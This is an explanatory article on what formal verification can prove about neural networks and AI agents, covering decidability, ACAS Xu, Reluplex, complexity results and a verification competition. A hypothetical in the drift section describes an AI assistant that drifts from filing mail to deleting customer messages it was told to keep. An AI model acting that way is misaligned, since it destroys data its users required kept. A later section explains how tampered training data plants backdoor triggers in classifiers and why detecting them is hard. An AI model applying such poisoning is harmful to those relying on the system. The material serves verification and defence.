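# What formal verification can prove about AI systems, and why it cannot rule out drift after deployment

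## What a formal proof covers, what decidable means, and three kinds of drift

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program, a circuit or a neural network behaves. Testing runs a system on some inputs and compares the results with what the engineers expected, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a stated range. Chip designers and the makers of safety-critical software have relied on such proofs for decades. Researchers have since applied the methods to neural networks, to programs that AI writes, and to AI agents, in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

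The appeal of formal proof is clearest where failures must be very rare. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical systems must have a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, which AI components alone cannot currently guarantee. At that rate, a single machine would fail about once in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous operation, so ordinary testing is a poor way to show that a system is this reliable.

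A formal proof applies to a fixed mathematical description under fixed assumptions, but AI systems change in use. The data change, the supplier releases an update, or an agent that works for days strays from its task. These are all commonly called "drift". How useful a proof remains after drift depends on exactly what it proved.

### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a system has a property. A property is a true-or-false statement about the system's behaviour, such as "the output never exceeds 1".

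The verifier needs a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system. (Here, the term never refers to an AI model.) It also needs a specification, which states in writing, and in mathematical form, the properties the system is meant to have. Finally, it needs assumptions about the environment, such as which inputs can arrive and how hard the car in front can brake. Almost nothing can be proved if these assumptions are kept to a minimum. For example, no braking system can avoid every collision if the other cars on the road may do anything at all.

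A very small example shows how the pieces fit. A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output max(0, x), so that it is linear in pieces. Take one with two units and a single input x:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

The specification is y ≤ 1, and the assumption is that x lies between 0 and 1. The proof needs only two cases to cover the infinitely many inputs in that range. If x is at most ½, the first unit outputs 0 and y equals 1 − 2x, which is at most 1. If x is above ½, the second unit outputs 0 and y equals 2x − 1, which is also at most 1.

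If x can instead go up to 1.2, the property fails, because x = 1.2 gives y = 1.4. An input on which the system violates the property is called a counterexample. Engineers often value one more than a proof because it points to something they can fix.

A verifier can also return "unknown" if its method is too coarse to determine whether the property holds, or it can reach a time limit. Neither outcome is evidence that the property is false. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it settles every instance given enough time. Most designers insist on soundness and give up completeness when necessary.

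A successful run always proves a statement of the form *for every input x, if x satisfies the assumptions, then the formal model's output on x satisfies the specification.* The proof does not cover inputs that violate the assumptions.

### Four families of tools

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula with arithmetic true. To verify that the little network's output y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1, an engineer gives the solver the negation of that property, which is that x is between 0 and 1, y follows the formula above, and y is greater than 1. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exist, the property holds.

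Model checkers suit systems that move from state to state. A lift controller, for example, might have a few thousand combinations of floor, door position and motor setting. The model checker searches every state the controller can reach for one where the door is open and the motor is running. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of steps that led there.

Abstract interpreters trade precision for speed. They compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every output the system can produce and possibly others. On the two-unit network, the simplest version tracks only an interval for each value. With x between 0 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two units are never active together, but the intervals don't capture that. The method therefore cannot prove y ≤ 1 and returns "unknown". It could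 prove y ≤ 2 almost instantly.

A proof assistant is a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks each step of a proof written by a person or an AI. It can handle mathematics far beyond the reach of automatic tools, but somebody has to supply the proof, which used to be the obstacle. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labour and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that AI had produced in 11 days. Hales calls such machine formalisation "a practical reality".

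Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to examine the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes without proving it, such as the processor model, the specification and the proof checker. A mistake there can make a flawless proof worthless. Coverage also needs examining. It is the share of a system's components, inputs, running time and required properties for which a proof exists. A car maker might have a perfect proof for the braking controller and none for the camera that feeds it.

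### Decidable, confirmable, undecidable

A question here means a whole family of instances, such as "does this program ever stop?" asked of every possible program. A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no for every instance. It is confirmable ("semi-decidable" in textbooks) if some algorithm eventually returns yes for every true instance but may run forever on the others. It is undecidable if no algorithm can always stop with the correct answer, regardless of the programmer's skill or the machine's speed.

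The standard example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Halting is still confirmable, because we can run the program and answer yes if it stops. But running it for a year without seeing it stop doesn't show that it never will. Whether a program stops on *every* input is a harder question, and is not even confirmable.

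Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, that is, of which outputs they produce for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and some lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program has it. It is therefore undecidable whether a program ever outputs a negative number, whether it computes squares, or whether it does the same thing as another given program.

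The theorem covers what a program computes, but not how it is written or how long it takes to run. Whether a program's text contains a loop is decidable by reading the text, and whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input is decidable by running it for a thousand steps. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, in a language that can express every computation and with no limit on memory.

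Particular programs can be proved correct, although people often read Rice's theorem as ruling this out. Undecidability only rules out a single algorithm that works for all instances. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that multiplies its input by itself and returns the result computes squares. In the technical sense, a single yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody yet knows which. Checking a finished proof is also decidable, so an organisation can require a proof with every program and reject any program without a valid one, though it will also reject some programs that were fine.

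Real computers have finite memory, so every question about their behaviour is in principle decidable by going through all the states. This is impractical because even one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power 8.6 billion possible states.

### Which kinds of arithmetic are decidable

Much of automated verification works by translating questions about a system into a decidable fragment, a restricted logical language in which an algorithm can correctly answer every question. Small differences in what the language allows can determine whether it is decidable. All the formulas below may use "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists".

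| Language | What a formula may contain | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Variables that are true or false | Decidable | Try every assignment |
| Fixed-width machine integers | For example 64-bit numbers, added and multiplied | Decidable | Finitely many values |
| Linear integer arithmetic | Whole numbers, addition, comparison | Decidable | An algorithm eliminates the variables one by one |
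| Linear real arithmetic | The same over the real numbers | Decidable | Special case of the next row |
| Polynomial arithmetic over the reals | Addition, multiplication, comparison | Decidable | Again by eliminating variables |
| The same with the exponential function | Also eˣ | Open | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Integer arithmetic with multiplication | Whole numbers, addition, multiplication | Undecidable | Can encode the halting problem |
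| Real arithmetic with the sine function | Also sin x | Undecidable | Can define the whole numbers |

For n true-or-false variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, which *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) calls the "obvious upper bound". Mojżesz Presburger found the decision method for linear integer arithmetic in 1929. Alfred Tarski's theorem on polynomial arithmetic over the reals, published in 1951, is the starting point of *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026). Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide integer arithmetic with multiplication, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that even whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution is undecidable.

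Adding multiplication makes integer arithmetic undecidable but leaves real arithmetic decidable, even though the reals contain the integers. This is because no formula of polynomial arithmetic can pick the integers out of the reals. Any set of real numbers that such a formula defines consists of finitely many intervals and isolated points, and the integers are infinitely many isolated points. Adding sine makes real arithmetic undecidable too. A formula can then define π as the smallest positive number whose sine is zero, and x is an integer exactly when sin(πx) = 0. Every question about integer arithmetic can therefore be written as a question about the reals with sine.

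The exponential function does not oscillate like this. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the sets definable with it again consist of finitely many pieces. This rules out proving undecidability by defining the integers, but it does not provide an algorithm. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie found an algorithm that works if Schanuel's conjecture holds at least for real numbers. Roughly, the conjecture rules out unexpected polynomial relations between numbers and their exponentials. It would solve the problem that computing digits can eventually show that a quantity differs from zero, but can never confirm that it is exactly zero. Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof of the conditional result, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still lists the decidability of the real numbers with the exponential function as a conjecture in September 2026.

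This matters for AI because many neural networks use the exponential, for instance to turn scores into probabilities, so idealised versions of them with exact real numbers fall in the open row. ReLU networks need only linear real arithmetic.

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments for a formula with 100 variables would take about 40 trillion years at a billion assignments a second. In 1985, Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a faster method for 3-SAT, the case where the formula is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. As Cook explains, its running time for n variables grows like 1.618ⁿ, which cuts the time for 100 variables to something like 25,000 years. These are worst-case times, and practical solvers often finish far sooner on the formulas that engineers give them.

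The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT must take exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, with a proof formalised in Lean. For any fixed ε above zero, the algorithm's running time is below $2^{εn}$ once n is large enough.

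In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to work out how large a formula must be before its algorithm differs from exhaustive search. The version that attains the main theorem's bound does not differ below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer's memory can hold. So the theory of how much computation verification requires has changed a great deal, but this algorithm doesn't help an engineer with a slow solver. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the P versus NP problem, remains open.

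### Three kinds of drift

Input drift is a change, after deployment, in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to the right answers. Both can affect a spam filter. New scams use wording that the filter's makers never saw. Familiar wording can also change in meaning. Messages saying "your parcel is waiting" used to come mostly from couriers and now come mostly from scammers. This second kind of drift is harder to notice because the incoming messages look normal.

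System change is a change in the deployed system itself, whether in its weights (the numbers set during training), prompts, tools, compiler or hardware. For example, a company's customer-service chatbot works well on Friday. Over the weekend, the supplier replaces the AI model behind it. On Monday, though nobody at the company has changed anything, the chatbot promises refunds that the company does not offer.

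The two-unit network shows how these changes affect a proof. If a recalibrated sensor starts to send x = 1.2, the output is 1.4. If an update turns the first unit into max(0, 2.1x − 1), then x = 1 gives 1.1. In both cases the original proof is still correct for the old weights and inputs up to 1, but it no longer covers the network as it is now used.

Goal drift is a growing departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given, during a run or across runs. Sifakis defines a goal as a property of the agent's behaviour that the agent must achieve or maintain. He distinguishes transient goals, such as parking the car, which are finished once reached, from invariant goals, such as not hitting anybody, which must hold throughout.

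Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to clear out a mailbox but keep every message from a customer. In the morning it files newsletters. By the afternoon it is archiving customers' older complaints, and by evening it is deleting new ones. It is still meeting the transient goal of emptying the mailbox, but it has abandoned the invariant goal of keeping customers' messages. Its weights have not changed, and the mail is ordinary. The definition concerns the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent "wants" anything. A single slip would not count, because the departure has to grow.

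### Four reasons for a gap

When no proof covers some behaviour that matters, the explanation is usually one of four, and they call for quite different responses.

If the question is undecidable, no tool can settle every instance. The sensible options are then to restrict which programs are allowed, to ask for a proof with each program, or to accept that the tool will sometimes return "unknown".

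A verification question may be decidable but take too much computation to answer. A smaller network, a coarser approximation or a better algorithm can help, so a question that is impractical this year may become practical next year. Poor scaling is one of the two main complaints about formal verification in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised.

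The report's other complaint is that many properties people care about have no formula. This is a different problem, in which somebody specified the property wrongly or never specified it. "The car never drives above the speed limit" is easy to write as a formula, but "bad things do not happen", another definition of safety that *Science of Safe AI* records, is not. Nobody has a formula that separates the pixels of a pedestrian from the pixels of everything else. Context makes specification harder, because a robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, while the same spill in the home of someone who needs assistance can do harm. A wrong specification is arguably more dangerous than a missing one, because engineers can still complete the proof. They may prove that a car keeps two metres from every object it *detects*, and the theorem stays true even when the car hits a cyclist whom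 the camera missed.

Finally, the system may not hold enough information to determine the needed fact. For example, two patients may have identical scans even though one is healthy and the other has a tumour too small to show. A deterministic program that receives only the scan must give both patients the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. A program that answers at random cannot be reliably right about both either. Solving this problem requires new information, from another test or from waiting, rather than more computing power or a better specification.

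The same limit applies to runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a running system and report or block violations of a property. A monitor can check a car's speed against the limit because the car measures its speed, but it cannot check whether "this patient is healthy" is true when the patient's actual condition is still unknown. *Science of Safe AI* identifies this lack of ground truth during operation as the main limitation of monitoring.

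## Collision-avoidance networks: a question that can always be decided

ACAS Xu is an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions and speeds of the aircraft and of a nearby "intruder" to choose one of five advisories, such as a left turn. An early version looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its developers worried that the table was too large for certified avionics hardware, so they trained neural networks to replace it. The networks need less than 3 megabytes.

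*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program of the same name and uses it to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each. Earlier specialised verifiers had only handled very small networks, for instance ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

### The networks and the ten properties

Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance ρ and direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second.

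The developers picked nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained a separate network for each combination of these values with the five possible previous advisories, making 45 networks. Each network takes the remaining five numbers as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of ReLU units, and outputs a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

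Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties that should hold throughout a region of inputs. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" does not get the best score. As a formula, with s for the scores, distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians:

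if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_intruder ≥ 960,
then s_clear > min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right)

A counterexample would be an input in this box for which s_clear is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. These conditions are all linear inequalities, which matters for the method.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
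|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear" is not best | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: "clear" is not best | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
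| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" is best | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" is best | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: a strong turn is never best | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" is best | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" is best | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
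| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" is best | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex ran 171 checks, each testing one property on one network. It proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36, and timed out in 5. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing time in total.

Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 failures of property 2 was acceptable, so the property needed correcting. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and after a turn they may favour another turn even when the intruder is far away.

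### Why the question is decidable

A ReLU unit is active if its input z is at least 0, so that ReLU(z) = z, and inactive if z is at most 0, so that ReLU(z) = 0. Both definitions include z = 0, where they give the same output. In either case the output is a linear function of the input. So once we fix every unit in a network as active or inactive, the whole network becomes linear, and the question becomes one in linear real arithmetic.

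Take a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and two units:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property is y ≤ 1. Two units have four activation patterns.

If both units are active, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are both at least 0, so x₁ = x₂ and y = 0. If both are inactive, the two differences are both at most 0, so again x₁ = x₂ and y = 0. If only the first unit is active, y = x₁ − x₂, which cannot exceed 1 because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 0. If only the second is active, y = x₂ − x₁, which cannot exceed 1 by the same argument with the inputs swapped. Every input fits at least one of these four patterns, so y never exceeds 1.

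A computer can do the same for any ReLU network and any property made of linear inequalities. For each pattern, it lists the linear equations of the network, the inequalities that make each unit active or inactive, the assumptions about the inputs, and the negation of the property. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities, then either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists. The number of patterns is finite, so the procedure always stops with the right answer.

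The verification of ReLU networks is decidable. The mistaken claim on some web pages that it is undecidable probably comes from Rice's theorem, which does not apply here because a network like those in ACAS Xu passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the patterns

A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible patterns of active and inactive units, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex delays deciding whether each unit is active or inactive for as long as possible.

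Reluplex builds on the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. Simplex starts with a trial value for every variable and repairs violated bounds one after another. Reluplex adds two variables for each unit, b for its input and f for its output, and allows trial values where f does not yet equal max(0, b).

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the two-unit network can output 0.5 or more. All the trial values start at 0. Reluplex raises y to 0.5. This breaks the equation y = f₁ + f₂, so it raises f₁ to 0.5 as well. Now the first unit has an output of 0.5 but an input of 0, so Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5. Because b₁ = x₁ − x₂, it must also raise x₁ to 0.5. That makes b₂ equal to −0.5, which is consistent with f₂ = 0, so all the constraints now hold. The answer is yes, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, and Reluplex found it without trying out any patterns.

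Proving y ≤ 1 does require a split into cases, but two are enough because fixing the state of the first unit also settles the state of the second. If the first unit is active, b₁ is at least 0. The equations give b₂ = −b₁, so b₂ is at most 0, the second unit outputs 0, and y = b₁ ≤ 1. If the first unit is inactive, y equals the second unit's output, which is at most 1.

Something similar happened on the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex split on a unit only after repairing it five times, and after each split it recalculated the range of values the other units could take. A unit whose input can only be positive must be active, so it needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest. When a branch led to a contradiction, Reluplex also identified the earlier split responsible and could undo several splits at once. For property 3 it needed 52,080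 splits over 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The optimisation program Gurobi answered three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat answered two each, and the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none. Reluplex was fast partly because it used floating-point arithmetic, but rounding errors meant that the implementation, unlike the algorithm, was not guaranteed to be sound.

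### Why the problem is NP-complete

No known method is fast on every ReLU network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

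Katz and colleagues stated the result, but in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. For membership in NP, the original proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate. It did not limit how many digits the counterexample might have, so checking it could in principle take too long. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per unit. Linear programming can then check in polynomial time whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

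The other half translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. Suppose the formula has n variables, and one of its conditions is "a or b or not c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and a single hidden layer with two kinds of unit.

For each variable x, a pair of units computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance of x from ½. This distance reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. For each condition, one more unit measures whether the condition fails. For "a or b or not c", this unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 0 if at least one part of the condition is true and 1 if none is.

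The output is the sum of the distances minus the failures. It equals n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds, so any method for deciding whether the network ever outputs n/2 can also solve 3-SAT. In the original version of this construction, the test for inputs of 0 or 1 wrongly accepted every value in between.

Proving that a property *holds* means showing that no counterexample exists. This is the complement of an NP-complete problem, so it is co-NP-complete, and it also has a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if P = NP.

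The construction uses one input for every variable in the formula, whereas an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, proved that for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of units. Each unit switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the space of inputs, and these boundaries cut the space into fewer regions than there are patterns of active and inactive units. In the two-unit example, both units switch along the line x₁ = x₂, which cuts the square into two regions. With five inputs, 300 boundaries make at most about 20 billion regions, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

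The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers, so this bound doesn't apply to them directly. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules the method out for a camera image with thousands of pixels.

### The same question for other networks

Small changes to the network or the question can move the problem into a different class, so the table gives the exact question for each result. A "linear region" is a set of inputs or outputs defined by a list of linear inequalities, and "exact numbers" means arithmetic without rounding.

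| Network | Question | Assumptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fixed number of layers | Does some input in a linear region give an output in a linear region? | Exact numbers | NP-complete |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | Do all inputs in a linear region give outputs in a linear region? | Exact numbers, fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, fixed regions | Polynomial in the number of units |
| Sigmoid and tanh units | Does some input and its output satisfy a combination of linear conditions? | Exact numbers | Open |
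| Sigmoid and tanh units | Does the largest output reach a threshold, give or take ε? | Bounded inputs, error ε allowed | NP-complete |
| Recurrent, ReLU units | Does the output ever reach 1? | Exact numbers, unlimited steps | Undecidable |
| Recurrent, ReLU units | Does the output reach 1 within k steps? | Exact numbers, k given | Decidable |
| Graph network, truncated ReLU | Does the network accept a node in some graph of any size? | Each node receives data only from its neighbours | Decidable; PSPACE-complete with integer weights |
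| Graph network, ordinary ReLU | Same | Exact numbers | Undecidable for some types |
| Transformer encoder | Does it accept some input of any length? | Exact numbers | Undecidable |
| Transformer with softmax attention and ReLU units | Does some input in a region give an output in a region? | Exact numbers, fixed input length | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| ReLU, already in fixed-width arithmetic | Does some input meeting one specification give an output meeting another? | Linear or bit-vector specifications | NP-complete |
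| ReLU, bit width supplied separately | Same | Bit-vector specifications, fixed-point numbers | PSPACE-complete |

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, S-shaped alternatives to ReLU that contain the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification of networks with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable. Whether that arithmetic is decidable is still unknown.

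An algorithm for that arithmetic would also decide questions about the networks, since the arithmetic can express all their units. The reverse also holds, though this is less obvious because a question about a network uses only "there exists", while the arithmetic also allows "for every", in any combination. Every formula of real arithmetic with the exponential function has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", so the networks can express just as much. In practice an engineer can usually accept a small error, and then the problem is again NP-complete.

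A recurrent network feeds its results back into itself at the next step. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such networks can imitate any computer program if their numbers are exact, because a single number with enough digits can serve as unlimited memory. The halting problem therefore applies to them too, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network will ever reach a given output. If the number of steps is limited to k, the question is decidable again, because an engineer can chain k copies of the network and treat them as one long ReLU network.

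Graph neural networks work on data such as molecules or road maps and compute a value for each node from those of its neighbours. The input can be a graph of any size, so fixing the activation patterns no longer leaves finitely many cases. In *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) found that decidability depends heavily on whether the units' outputs are bounded. With truncated ReLU, which stops rising once its input reaches 1, verification is decidable if nodes receive data only from their neighbours. With ordinary ReLU, some of the corresponding questions become undecidable. Using fixed-width numbers also makes verification decidable, though still computationally hard (*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, 2025).

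Today's language models use the transformer architecture. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved in 2024 that it is undecidable whether an idealised transformer encoder, which reads a text and accepts or rejects it, accepts any text at all. The proof assumes texts of unlimited length and exact numbers. A deployed language model has neither, so questions about its output on a single input text are decidable in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum input length of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ texts of full length, so decidability alone is of little practical use.

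Real hardware stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, and there has been some confusion about how this affects verification. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying such "quantised" networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula, which can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers believe that it contains much harder problems than NP, so the result can seem to show that rounding makes verification harder.

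*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this is too simple. For a network already in 8-bit or 32-bit form, verification is NP-complete with either kind of specification, just as it is for exact numbers. The complexity rises to PSPACE when the bit width is a separate part of the question and the specification uses bit-vectors. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to write, but a counterexample at that width may need a million bits for each input, so it is no longer a short certificate. For floating-point numbers with an exponent of unlimited width, the exact complexity class is still an open question.

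### Security properties and uncertain weights

So far the specification has described what a network should output for a region of inputs. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026), Wurm asked how hard it is to verify other properties of a trained network that a buyer might want to know. For ReLU networks with exact numbers, the difficulty depends on how the property combines "for every" and "there exists".

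Three properties are no harder to check, in this classification, than ordinary verification, since all are co-NP-complete. The first is non-interference, which means that changing the secret inputs never changes the output as long as the public inputs stay the same. The second is monotonicity, for example that a credit-risk score never falls when a given risk factor rises. The third is that any two inputs in a given region whose outputs fall in a given output region lie within a stated distance of each other, so the output reveals roughly what the input was. Exact non-interference is rarely useful, though, because a trained network will usually fail it by a tiny amount if the secret had any correlation with the training data.

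Detecting backdoors is harder. Somebody who tampers with the training data can make an image classifier choose a particular class whenever a small patch of pixels has certain values. To detect such a backdoor, a scanner must decide whether there exists a patch, with values from a finite list, that puts *every* image carrying it in the target class. Because "there exists" is followed by "for every", the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP and co-NP, and Wurm proved it complete for that class. A scanner that calls an ordinary verifier only a polynomial number of times therefore cannot find every backdoor, unless many complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are the same.

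The result on uncertain weights is the most relevant to drift. Suppose a network will receive small updates from its supplier, or the memory chips storing its weights occasionally corrupt one. A proof that a property holds for every set of weights within a small range would still apply after any change within that range. In a unit that computes ReLU(wx − 1), an ordinary verifier treats w as a fixed number, so wx is linear in x. If w can vary too, wx is a product of two unknowns, and the question is no longer one of linear arithmetic.

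Tarski's algorithm covers polynomials over the reals, so it can still decide whether some permitted weights and some permitted input lead to an unsafe output. But Wurm proved that this problem is as hard as determining whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It is just as hard for networks without ReLU units, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time, and narrowing the range of the weights doesn't make it easier. The proof relies on networks using the same stored weights in two places, as image-processing networks routinely do. For networks that use each weight only once, the complexity is still unknown.

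### What the ACAS Xu proofs leave out

Five of the 171 checks in the ACAS Xu proofs took too much computation, but the more serious gaps concern what the properties cover. None of these gaps comes from undecidability.

Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. At the speeds it assumes, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same height they are less than a second from collision. A strong turn changes the heading by at most 3 degrees in that time, which is unlikely to prevent the collision. The proof does not cover the same head-on encounter at 20,000 feet, when a turn could still help. Only property 7 covers the full range of distances and directions, and Reluplex timed out on it. The inputs also describe a single intruder, so no property can cover an encounter with two.

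The distance ρ in the formula is the *measured* distance. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 100 feet, the proof of property 3 covers true distances from 1,600 to 1,700 feet, since the measurement always lies inside the box. If the sensor degrades until it is wrong by 500 feet, it can report 2,200 feet for an intruder at 1,700, which is an input the proof does not cover. No further analysis of the network can detect this input drift, because the true distance is not one of the network's inputs.

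Here, verification itself gave a reason to change the system by retraining the network. The counterexample to property 8 was an encounter in which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. But retraining would change the network's weights, so properties 1 to 4, which they had checked on the same network, would have to be checked again.

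The proofs also do not show that the advisory rules are right. Property 3 only requires that some turn scores better than "clear of conflict", so a network that always turned *towards* the intruder would satisfy it. Comparing the network with the lookup table is a stricter test, but the table was itself optimised using a mathematical model of how encounters unfold. If that model is wrong about how intruders behave, a network that reproduces the table perfectly will reproduce its mistakes. The proofs also do not model how both aircraft move after each advisory, so they cannot show whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

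## The neural network verification competition: what current tools prove and at what size

In 2017, Reluplex took about ten days of computing time to finish 166 checks on the ACAS Xu networks. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks in a slightly larger version of that test, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. These included property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs.

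The 186 questions come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which researchers have held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

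Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools competed on 3,373 questions about 467 networks. These questions made up the 24 test sets, or "benchmarks", of the regular track, and an extended track had six more benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, settled 3,164 of the regular-track questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

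Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN.

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, and PyRAT. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. On the 16 benchmarks in both years' regular tracks, the winner's share of settled questions rose from 95% to 97%.

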